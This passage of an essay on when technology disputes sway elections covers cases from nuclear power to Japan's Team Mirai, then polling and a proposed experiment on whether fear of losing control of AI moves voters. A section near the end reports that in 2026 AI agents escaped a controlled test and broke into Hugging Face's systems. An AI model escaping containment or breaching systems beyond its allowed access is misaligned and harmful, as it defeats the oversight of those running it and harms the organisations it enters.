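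Voters also mostly punished the politicians responsible. The federal Liberal Party had no power over the turbines, and it lost only one or two points within three kilometres of them. Most people in rural Ontario could tell the federal and provincial Liberals apart, unlike the voters Achen and Bartels describe, who blame a president for shark attacks.

Even so, the effect was small across the province. It faded beyond about three kilometres, and Stokes puts the total loss at about 6,050 votes, roughly 0.1% of all votes cast. The Liberals fell one seat short of a majority and newspapers blamed the turbines, but she notes that the turbines may not have changed the result in any district. She also couldn't measure how many votes the policy won in the cities, though in a 2010 poll 90% of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region.

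The government nevertheless stopped approving new turbines. The model of a committed minority explains this decision better than the vote totals. But turbines don't always reduce a party's support. In the United States, Democrats have gained votes in places where developers built them.

### Industrial robots

Robots replaced factory workers for years without becoming a campaign issue. In the 2016 US presidential election, Donald Trump blamed trade deals and immigrants for the decline of manufacturing. Neither he nor Hillary Clinton proposed to limit robots, so workers who had lost their jobs to machines could vote out of anger about the loss but could not choose between the two candidates on that issue.

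To estimate a region's exposure to robots, economists usually multiply each industry's share of the region's workers by the number of robots that industry added per thousand workers, then add up the results. If carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers and other industries added none, a region with 30% of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 3, and one with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. If Republicans gained more in the more exposed regions, robots may be the reason.

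Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found that support for Trump was significantly higher in areas more exposed to robots, even after they accounted for trade and offshoring. They estimate that Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election.

Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that helped him a little could have decided the election. The calculation assumes that everything else would have stayed the same without robots, but some factories might have closed or moved abroad. Areas with many robots also have many factory workers, who may have liked what Trump said about trade whether or not a robot threatened their jobs.

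Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured how exposed individual voters in Western Europe were to automation. They estimated the probability that each person would have held each job in the labour market before automation, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop and would look safe if judged by their current job. They combined those probabilities with how easily machines can do each job and how quickly the person's country was adopting robots.

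In an invented example, a man with vocational training in an industrial region had a 60% chance of being a machine operator, a job with an automation score of 0.9, and a 40% chance of being a salesman, a job with a score of 0.2. His vulnerability before counting the pace of robot adoption is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, whatever job he holds today.

People more vulnerable to automation tended to support the radical right more strongly. The result held when Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. They had found something similar in *We Were The Robots* (2019), where more exposed people were also less satisfied with the government and with democracy, and felt less able to influence politics. They don't claim that robots alone explain support for the radical right. Piero Stanig told PsyPost (*Exposure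 to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*) that he and his colleagues suspect the anger went to the right partly because labour unions had declined.

So people hurt economically by robots seem to have voted differently, but mostly for parties that promised action on immigration or trade. Candidates who campaigned on automation fared badly. Benoît Hamon proposed a tax on robots in the French presidential election of 2017 and won 6% of the vote. Andrew Yang warned Americans about automation in the 2020 Democratic primaries and dropped out after two states. Both had other weaknesses, but it is not clear that voters angry about lost jobs wanted candidates to talk about automation.

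### Net neutrality and mass surveillance

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block or slow websites, or charge them for faster delivery. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission repealed the US rules by a vote of three Republicans to two Democrats. In a University of Maryland poll that month, 83% of registered voters opposed the repeal, including 75% of Republicans.

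The Senate voted 52 to 47 in May 2018 to restore the net neutrality rules, with only three Republicans in favour, but the House never voted on the measure. Voters could therefore easily find out which party was to blame. Activists promised to punish Republicans in that November's midterms. Democrats won the House, but voters in the exit poll most often named healthcare as the top issue, and net neutrality is not known to have decided any race. Mike Coffman of Colorado, the first House Republican to sign a petition to force a vote on restoring the rules, lost his seat by about 11 points.

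The opposition was broad but probably shallow. The Maryland researchers explained the proposal and gave respondents arguments from both sides before asking for an opinion. That is a sensible way to learn what people think of a technical question, but it doesn't show what they will remember when they vote. The repeal took effect in June 2018, and most people's internet worked as before. An unelected commission made the decision, so voters' own representatives were only indirectly responsible.

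In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of nearly everyone's telephone calls. Millions of people learned that the programme applied to them, but they couldn't see or feel any harm from it, and many considered it a reasonable protection against terrorism.

The bigger obstacle to voting on surveillance was that both parties were divided. In July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against an amendment to end the collection of phone records, with 111 Democrats and 94 Republicans in favour. The programme had begun under a Republican president and continued under a Democratic one, so voters could not punish those responsible by choosing one party over the other.

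Voters who opposed NSA surveillance could vote for individual critics of the agency, but there is little sign that these candidates benefited. Senator Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat who had warned about the surveillance before Edward Snowden did, lost his seat in 2014 after a campaign largely about abortion and contraception. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, made opposition to the NSA a major theme of his presidential campaign and left the race in February 2016 after winning less than 5% of the vote in Iowa.

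Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. A court had just ruled the program unlawful, and the law the government relied on was about to expire, so Congress had to vote. Public anger may have helped, but there is no good evidence that lost votes at elections did.

### The protest against SOPA and PIPA

In one case the public changed a technology policy without an election. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the Protect IP Act (PIPA), would have let courts order American companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Film and music companies supported the bills, which had many sponsors in both parties.

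On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia replaced its English pages for 24 hours with a message protesting two online piracy bills, and helped visitors find their representatives' contact details. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected about seven million signatures. By ProPublica's count, 80 members of Congress supported the bills and 31 opposed them when the protest began. A day later, 65 supported them and 101 opposed them. Congressional leaders shelved both bills that week.

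The protest made people notice a harm that hardly anyone would otherwise have seen, because the website they wanted was gone. Members of Congress then received more calls and emails in a day than many issues produce in a year. They didn't know how many of these people would base their November vote on the bills, and had little reason to find out, since dropping the bills was easy. As in Arnold's account, the possibility of losing votes was enough to persuade them.

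The bills' defeat was partly a victory for business. Some of the largest technology companies opposed them, and few groups of citizens can put a message in front of everyone who uses a search engine. The protesters also demanded only that Congress do nothing, and it is much harder to make Congress pass a law this way. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who had introduced SOPA, won re-election that November with about 60% of the vote.

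### Parties built on technology

A new party can let people vote directly on a technology issue. The Swedish Pirate Party was founded in 2006 to reform copyright, protect privacy and legalize file sharing. It won 0.6% of the vote in that year's national election. In April 2009 a Swedish court convicted four men over The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and the party's membership more than doubled within days. In June it won 7.1% of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament.

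Fifteen months after the 2009 European election, Sweden's Pirate Party fell back to 0.65% in the national election. Its total dropped from about 226,000 votes to 38,000 even though far more people voted. The obvious explanation is that most Swedes see little at stake in European elections, so they are willing to vote on copyright. When they choose a national government, they also consider taxes, schools and hospitals.

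The German Pirates rose more slowly and fell just as far.

| Election | German Pirate Party |
|---|---|
| Federal, September 2009 | 2.0% |
| Berlin, September 2011 | 8.9% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, May 2012 | 7.8% |
| Federal, September 2013 | 2.2% |
| Berlin, September 2016 | 1.7% |

In the spring of 2012, the German Pirate Party was above 10% in some national polls. Many of its voters seem to have wanted to protest against the established parties rather than change internet policy. The party then argued in public about its leaders and took a long time to agree on an economic policy. The 2013 election came three months after Snowden's first disclosures, which had caused an outcry in Germany. That timing should have helped a party devoted to digital privacy, but it won only 0.2 percentage points more than in 2009.

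Pirate parties did better in Iceland, winning 14.5% of the vote in 2016, and in the Czech Republic, winning 10.8% in 2017. In both countries they campaigned heavily against corruption, and many more people vote on corruption than on copyright.

Japan's Team Mirai is the first party with a clear connection to AI to win a significant number of seats. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, founded it in May 2025. Two months later it won one seat in the upper house with about 2.6% of the party-list vote. In the lower-house election of February 2026 it won 11 of 465 seats with roughly 7% of the list vote.

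Team Mirai wants to use software and AI to make government work better and to gather citizens' views, so it doesn't ask people to vote against AI. It also stood out in 2026 for declining to promise a cut in the consumption tax when nearly every other party promised one. Some people probably voted for it because they worried about public debt, or because Anno seemed competent and new. Its success suggests that a party of engineers can attract voters, but is only weak evidence that they were voting on AI. The Pirates' record is also a reason to wait for a second lower-house election before calling that success lasting.

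### The cases compared

| Case | Was the harm visible? | Did the parties differ? | Whom could voters blame? | What did the vote do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Baden-Württemberg, 2011 | Yes, but in Japan | Yes, until the CDU's reversal | An unpopular premier | Probably changed the government |
| Nuclear power, Netherlands, 1986 | Yes, with some fallout | Yes | A popular prime minister | No clear effect |
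| Wind turbines, Ontario, 2011 | Yes, within a few kilometres | Yes | The provincial government | Cost the Liberals about 6,050 votes |
| Robots, United States and Western Europe | Lost jobs were, the cause often wasn't | Not on robots | Mostly trade, immigrants and those in power | Helped Trump and the radical right |
| Net neutrality, United States, 2018 | Hardly | Yes | Republicans and an unelected commission | No known effect |
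| NSA surveillance, United States, 2013–16 | Revealed, but not felt | No, both were divided | Presidents of both parties | No known effect |
| SOPA and PIPA, United States, 2012 | Only because of the protest | No | The bills' sponsors | None, since Congress gave way first |
| Pirate Parties, Sweden and Germany | To people who shared files | Yes, through a new party | Established parties | A brief rise, then collapse |
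| Team Mirai, Japan, 2025–26 | No particular harm | Yes, through a new party | Nobody in particular | 11 lower-house seats, for mixed reasons |

Governments lost votes over a named technology in Baden-Württemberg and Ontario, where people could see a harm, tell the parties' positions apart and identify someone responsible. The same conditions held in the Netherlands, but the government stayed in power. These conditions therefore seem to make an electoral effect possible without making it likely. Without them, opposition to the repeal of net neutrality did not sway elections in the United States, even though it was more widespread than support for closing reactors was in most countries after Chernobyl.

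The measured effects are also small. Shifts of a few points in Baden-Württemberg and less than one point in each of three American states mattered because the contests were close. Voters often influenced policy more than the election results would suggest. Merkel gave up nuclear power, Ontario stopped approving turbines and Congress dropped SOPA, in each case because politicians feared losing support or had lost a little.

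Among AI issues, data centres most resemble the turbines, and lost office jobs would resemble the robots. Rules on how companies test their AI systems look more like net neutrality, because a large majority supports them but most people can't feel their effects.

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often technology issues affect elections. People remember Fukushima and the Pirates because something surprising happened, and researchers are more likely to study, and journals to publish, cases that show an effect. Disputes that had no effect on an election are probably far more common than the table suggests. Nine cases are also too few to separate the influence of visible harm from that of a party difference or an unpopular incumbent. A fairer test would list every technology dispute that reached the front pages in several countries over, say, forty years, and fill in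 the first three columns for each before anyone looked up the election results.

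## Whether fear of losing control of AI attaches to candidates

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled American adults in late September 2026, and about eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. That concern can affect an election only if people connect it to a candidate. Americans who hold it have no clear guide to where the parties stand, whereas voters in Baden-Württemberg knew which parties wanted to close nuclear reactors.

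### What people say about pace, harm and control

In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many people wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. About half considered promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

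Most voters wanted to slow AI development before today's systems existed. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 YouGov survey in which 72% of voters preferred to slow it down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, commissioned the survey. Three years later, YouGov (2026) found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The questions differ, so the small drop isn't meaningful, but the majority doesn't seem to have grown while AI became far more capable.

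Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, also shows a return to an earlier level. The share of adults who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share reached a new level, rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, though young people are also the least likely to vote in midterms.

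In Gallup's poll, 39% said AI does more harm than good, well below the two-thirds of voters who gave a similar answer in the exit poll. This is probably because Gallup lets people say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. If about half of them had chosen harm when required to pick a side, the two results would match.

Chapman University asked about AI for the first time in its 2026 survey of what Americans fear. Of more than 1,200 respondents, 51.9% were afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7% of AI harming the economy, according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (2026). Corrupt government officials came first, at 61.1%. AI's exact rank means little, because the margin of error is nearly four points and the fears from third to tenth place are too close to separate. Still, both AI fears came ahead of climate change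 and of not having enough money for the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Like Pew's ratings of concern, the survey doesn't make respondents choose one concern over another, and neither AI fear is about losing control of AI.

### Catastrophe, control and slow dependence

In the 2023 YouGov survey, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and about three in four in each party believed it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both honestly agree that AI "could" do these things.

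Blue Rose Research found that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls this a science-fiction hypothetical and points instead to another result from the same research, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. The two results are compatible, because a person can like the AI she uses at work and dread a system that outperforms everyone. Most people also don't see superhuman AI as purely hypothetical. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority expected it to be developed, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

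Poll questions about human control in general don't show what people would give up for it. Human control is a valence issue, meaning that nearly everyone favors it, so 80% support is unsurprising.

Polls that mention a possible drawback of caution are more useful. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025 eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even when told that America might lose its lead. In a June survey for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety and security standards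 beat every alternative.

An advocacy group wrote the last of these surveys, but its results match those of the other two. Together they suggest that the most common argument against regulation doesn't change many minds. They are good evidence of voters' opinions but almost no evidence of the issue's salience. Losing a race with China is also a remote consequence, and asking voters to accept a higher electricity bill or a worse search engine would be a harder test of their support for regulation.

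Pollsters have hardly asked about slow dependence on AI. The nearest result is in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a summer survey of 5,154 adults in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions without supervision. Coinlive reports that Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and that 56% named cognitive dependency as a fear, second to job loss at 64%. That fear is about what relying on AI does to people's minds, so the result is weak evidence about institutions.

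The Rutgers question would also miss the gradual loss of control that researchers describe. The county council that came to depend on its budget system would have satisfied nearly everyone in the survey, because councillors still made the final decision. To find out whether people fear this, a pollster would have to ask about whether they could do without AI, for example by asking how worried they would be if their county could no longer run its schools, courts or payroll with its AI systems switched off.

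### Whether voters can tell the parties apart

Someone who fears losing control of AI still needs a reason to prefer one party, and most American voters don't have one. In late February and early March 2026, NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters which party was better at handling AI, and Republicans and Democrats were almost exactly level. In the full results, reproduced by The Greek Courier (2026), 33% said neither party was good at it and 24% said they were about the same. In the same poll, 57% thought the downsides of AI outweighed its benefits (The Washington Times, 2026), so voters were not indifferent to AI itself.

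The result depends heavily on the answer options offered. Fox News (2026) asked which party would handle AI better, and nearly everyone answered. The figures for the later AP-NORC poll come from *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026).

| Who would handle AI better? | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, the same or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
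| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |

The Fox News figures mostly reflect which party people already support. When respondents had to choose, 84% of Republicans picked their own party, and independents split 54% to 46% for the Democrats. The other two polls are better evidence of a party difference, and their results barely changed between March and September, despite all the news about AI that summer.

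The 56% for AP-NORC includes 39% who trusted neither party. CNN reported that 43% of voters in the November exit poll trusted neither on AI. These people may still see a difference between the parties. A voter who thinks the Democrats would do badly on AI and the Republicans would do worse could truthfully say she trusts neither and still vote on the issue. NBC News counted people who thought both parties were bad separately from people who thought the parties were about the same, and found more in the first group.

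Disapproval of Trump's AI policy doesn't automatically help Democrats. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more. At least 44% of adults therefore disapproved of Trump on AI without trusting the Democrats more.

Voters' uncertainty is understandable, because prominent Republicans disagree about regulating AI. Trump opposes new regulation because he thinks it would make the United States lose its lead over China. Swartz says Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, make the same argument. Instead of new regulation, the major AI companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. But Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has pushed for state AI laws. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make companies submit their most advanced systems to government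 tests, in part for the risk of losing control. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

Democrats are more inclined to regulate, but they disagree about how much. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them in the Senate, wants to pause construction of AI data centres. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to soften it. longform.social reports that she campaigned for re-election on making data centres pay more tax.

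Members of both parties had proposed AI bills, but Pointer notes that none was likely to advance before the midterms. Voters therefore had little except speeches by which to judge candidates. The clearest vote senators had cast, 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, showed no difference between the parties.

People may also guess a party's position on AI from how it uses the technology. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that Republicans would use AI more in their campaigns, and cited the AI-generated memes on White House accounts. Campaign use of AI would be a poor guide to how a Republican in Congress would vote on safety tests.

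A party difference may nevertheless be forming among ordinary voters. In YouGov's survey of late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's poll four months later, the shares were 76% and 54%, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 22. The two pollsters asked different questions, which could easily account for several points of that 17-point increase, but probably not all of it.

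If the change is real, many Republicans seem to have moved towards Trump's view, as Lenz's research would predict. They would then have no reason to vote against his candidates over AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party from a survey in which about 1,300 adults answered the same core questions in the winter and again in the early summer. A third round could check the change by showing whether Republicans became less worried after the second.

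For now, half of Republicans disagree with the president about the pace of AI. An opponent could try to use the issue to divide them, but she would first have to convince them that she would act differently. Pollsters could find out how hard that is by asking people to place each party on a scale from no AI rules to very strict ones. If most people placed the Democrats nearer the strict end and still didn't trust them, the problem would be perceived competence. If most people couldn't place either party, candidates would first have to tell voters where they stand.

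### Questions about how people would vote

In a survey by the polling firm Guidant, 80% said they would favour a candidate who backed "common-sense" AI regulation. This is very weak evidence about elections, partly because of the question's wording. "Common-sense" already implies that the regulation is good, and people who disagree completely about AI can each assume the candidate shares their idea of what is sensible.

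The candidate also has no party, opponent or other policies. As with a ballot measure, the answers therefore show people's opinions but not how much weight they give them. The 80% is the share of people who would choose a candidate based on AI policy if everything else were equal, which is rarely the case in real elections.

A simple check is to ask a random half of the sample about a candidate who opposes "red tape that would hold back American technology" instead. If 65% favoured him and 80% favoured the first candidate, at least 45% of people would probably have said yes to both, because the two shares add up to 145%. Those people would be responding to the pleasant wording of the descriptions.

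Other surveys have the same problem. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters consider it "essential or important" for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But people would probably want candidates to have a plan on almost any subject, and the question doesn't separate AI from jobs.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, with separate samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. It concludes that people are willing to vote against candidates over their stand on AI. The choice of states makes the survey more interesting than another national poll, because five of the six are Republican and AI would have to pull voters away from the party they usually support. But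 it is much easier to say you would vote against an unnamed candidate than to vote against your own, and a survey can't show what people will do when they vote.

### What experiments have tested

Experiments that vary what people read avoid some of these problems, because people don't have to explain what would influence their vote. Blue Rose Research's *New Research on Gas Prices* (2026) tested 21 campaign messages on 5,474 people in early May and measured how well each moved voters towards a Democratic candidate. The most effective messages were about the personal cost of petrol and Trump's broken promise to lower prices. If each person read one message and a further group read none, each group had only about 250 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups was nearly nine points. Showing people several messages or adjusting for how they voted before can reduce this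 error, but the exact ranking of similar messages is still not very reliable.

Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research (2026) had tested an advertisement about AI in a similar way. The script predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a number that ITIF says has no credible basis. The test can still measure whether the advertisement works on people who have just read it, but the result depends on a claim that an opponent could attack. The advertisement also appeals to fear of unemployment, so even a large effect would not show whether people vote on fear of losing control of AI.

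The petrol and AI tests also can't show which subject wins more votes, because they used different people at different times, and petrol prices were a pressing issue in May. A fair comparison would randomly assign people from a single sample to messages on AI, prices or healthcare, with the same fictional candidate in each.

Any effect is likely to be small. "The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver" (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reports 59 experiments on advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points.

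Frightening people about a technology may not change what they want from politicians. In three experiments reported in "No Rage Against the Machines" (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. They became more convinced that machines threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed much the same. She didn't test views on safety rules, which are more closely connected to the fear.

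Academic experiments have varied policies more often than candidates. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between two proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This is a good way to learn what kind of regulation people want, but it involves no candidates or parties.

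The experiment closest to gradual loss of control is about job applications. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) had people choose eight times between two hiring systems described by six features. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or only made suggestions. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Because the AI's role and the error rate varied independently, researchers can see whether people want human control for its own sake or only because they expect a human to catch mistakes.

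The reason people want humans to make decisions is central to gradual loss of control. If they want this only because AI makes errors, their objection to AI decisions will fade as AI improves, and they will have no reason to vote for a candidate who wants to keep humans in charge.

### An experiment on gradual loss of control

No published experiment appears to have varied a candidate's stand on gradual loss of control of AI. Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. For example, 2,000 registered voters could each choose eight times between an invented Democrat and an invented Republican running for governor.

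| What varies | Possible stands |
|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Cap price increases, or cut taxes on energy |
| Healthcare | Expand public insurance, or reduce spending on it |
| AI in public services | Replace staff wherever AI does the work as well for less money |
| | Keep enough trained staff to do the work without AI, at $50 a year per household |
| | Keep the same staff, at $200 a year per household |

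The candidates' stands on AI include a cost because institutions lose control gradually by accepting savings. In these stands, AI also does the work equally well, so a preference for keeping staff can't come from wanting fewer mistakes. Each candidate needs a believable set of stands, since people stop taking a party label seriously if no one in that party would hold those views. This is easier with AI because each party is so divided over it that a candidate from either could hold any of the three stands.

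If each AI stand appears equally often, one candidate would keep the staff and the other would replace them in about 7,100 of the 16,000 choices. Suppose the candidate who keeps the staff wins 54% of those choices, with a margin of error a little above one point, and the candidate from the voter's own party wins 75% of all choices. Keeping people able to do the work would then raise a candidate's share 4 points above an even split, compared with 25 points for sharing the voter's party. The same calculation for electricity and healthcare would show whether control affects choices as much as the issues that top the polls. Comparing the $50 and $200 versions would show how quickly support falls when control costs more.

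An average of 54% could also come from a committed minority, with 8% of people choosing that candidate every time and the rest splitting evenly. Researchers could check for this by counting the people who never chose the other candidate.

Real voters often don't know where candidates stand, so a second group of participants should see the AI line covered unless they click to read it. If only 20% click, and they have the same preferences as everyone else, the 4-point advantage shrinks to less than one point.

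The experiment should also test whether losing control gradually affects how people vote. One group would read only the first step, in which a county council buys an AI system that drafts its budget and saves money. Another would read about the whole fifteen years, up to the point where nobody can write a budget without the system. Both would then choose between a candidate who supports the purchase and one who opposes it. If 65% of the first group but only 25% of the second supported the purchase, a majority would support a first step whose outcome a majority would reject. A candidate who opposed the purchase in the first year would then lose votes, no matter how many people had told AP-NORC that they wanted AI to stay under human control.

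## What would make gradual loss of control a voting issue

A candidate who opposes a useful AI system in its first year asks voters to give up a visible benefit to avoid a danger they can't see. To win votes on the issue, she would probably need a harm that people notice, a link between the issue and something they already care about, a difference between the parties' positions, someone in office to blame, and a group that keeps campaigning on it.

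An imagined American state can show how a slow transfer of decisions to AI meets or fails these requirements.

| Year | What the AI does | What residents see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends a decision on each application for benefits | The average wait falls from 40 days to 10 |
| 3 | Decides the applications, while staff handle appeals | The wait falls to 2 days |
| 5 | Chooses where police patrol and which cases detectives take first | Burglaries fall by a fifth |
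| 7 | Drafts most bills | The legislature passes its budget on time |
| 10 | Decides appeals, reviews its own police plan and explains bills to legislators | Nothing new |

By year ten, voters have chosen three governors. In that time, the caseworkers and the legislature's lawyers have retired, and the state can no longer do their work without the AI.

### A harm people notice and already care about

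The state has 400,000 applicants a year. Before the AI, staff wrongly refused 8% of them, or 32,000 people. The AI wrongly refuses 2%, or 8,000. Those 8,000 people are harmed, but they are scattered across the state, and a politician who wanted to bring back the old system would have to defend 24,000 more mistakes a year.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes much the same situation. Crime and petty corruption may fall and services may improve, while elections continue but matter less. Officials who review the AI's decisions may need more AI to understand them. Residents lose the ability to correct the system, but find out only if they try. A woman who appeals a decision in year ten and asks for a person to explain it will get a clerk who reads out the AI's explanation. She'll probably be about as annoyed as people are by automated telephone menus.

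Gradual loss of control is easier to link to concerns voters already have. In April, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. But only 30% thought it hurt their own lives, and 43% said it made no difference to them.

An October poll measured a concern closer to gradual loss of control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction. The question was about individuals, not governments, but a candidate could plausibly extend the worry to a state that can't pay benefits without AI.

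In the imagined state, though, most of voters' existing concerns give them reasons to support the AI. Voters who care about crime see fewer burglaries, and those who care about poverty see faster payments.

### Parties, blame and allies

A Democratic governor bought the benefits system to shorten waiting times, and a Republican governor bought the policing system to cut crime and save money. Legislators of both parties used the drafting system because it worked well. Neither party can easily campaign against its own decisions, much as neither could easily campaign against the NSA's collection of phone records.

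Blame is just as hard to assign. A man who loses his disability benefits in year nine can find out that a procurement officer renewed the contract under rules set by a governor who left office five years earlier. No official ever decided to give up control, so he has no one to vote against for that decision.

The requirement for a group that keeps raising the issue looks easier to meet in the first few years. The caseworkers' union then has members, money and an obvious reason to object, and so do organizations for disabled people and civil liberties. But the union loses members as the AI replaces them, while the companies that run the systems gain revenue and can spend more on lobbying. The union, which is the group best placed to resist, is therefore strongest when the public has the least to complain about.

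### Focusing events

A sudden failure could change this. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or symbol that draws the attention of people in government to a problem. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Thomas Birkland defined the idea more precisely in 1997 as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

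Dramatic events vary widely in how much they change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get at least as much attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. New policy also tends to follow several similar events rather than a single one.

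If a faulty update stopped all benefit payments in the state for nine days in year six, the failure would fit every part of Birkland's definition. It would also give the union and the disability groups their best chance to argue that the state should be able to pay benefits without AI.

Slow problems usually reach politicians through statistics that get steadily worse. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of bird flu in the 2000s, which infected few people but worried officials for years. American policymakers had time to revise the liability laws for vaccines and the organization of emergency health services before any pandemic. So governments sometimes prepare for a slow danger without public alarm. But in this case they mostly prepared to cope with a pandemic and did little to make one less likely. That would be a poor strategy for AI if a loss of control can't be reversed.

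### The rise and decline of attention

Even a powerful event attracts attention only for a while. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the imagined state, the stages might go as follows.

1. **Before the problem is public.** For six years a few academics and the union warn about dependence on the AI, and hardly anyone listens.
2. **Alarmed discovery.** Payments stop. People are angry, and also confident that the government can fix the problem quickly.
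3. **Realizing the cost.** Restoring the old office would take 900 caseworkers at $80,000 each, or $72 million a year, and might bring back longer waits.
4. **Decline.** Some people get discouraged, some would rather not think about it and others are bored. A hurricane or a tax increase takes over the news.
5. **Afterwards.** The issue returns now and then, for instance on the anniversary of the failure.

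Downs thought that problems were likely to go through this cycle if most people don't suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they aren't, or are no longer, exciting. Gradual loss of control meets all three conditions for most of the ten years. Only 2% of applicants are wrongly refused, nearly everyone else gains from faster decisions, and few people want to watch a programme about who drafts bills.

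Gradual loss of control gets worse the longer people ignore it, so a state that misses its chance in year six will face a harder problem at its next chance. Downs argued that problems usually follow a different pattern, with conditions far worse before the public notices them than afterwards, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as cases.

An office or programme that a government sets up during a period of public alarm usually outlasts the alarm. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's theory and found that the government's organizational activity peaked at the height of public concern or just after it. Advocates who have a workable law ready at that moment may therefore achieve more than those who spend years trying to keep the public worried.

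### What the summer of 2026 changed

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. Anthropic then disclosed that its own systems had breached outside organizations. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over the danger of human extinction, and major AI companies called for slower development.

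The break-in was sudden, rare and a sign of worse to come, but it did not meet the rest of Birkland's definition. It harmed a company most voters had probably never heard of, and the public learned of it after the companies did.

Most measures of opinion and party trust barely moved.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too fast (YouGov, May; AP-NORC, September) | 65% | 64% |
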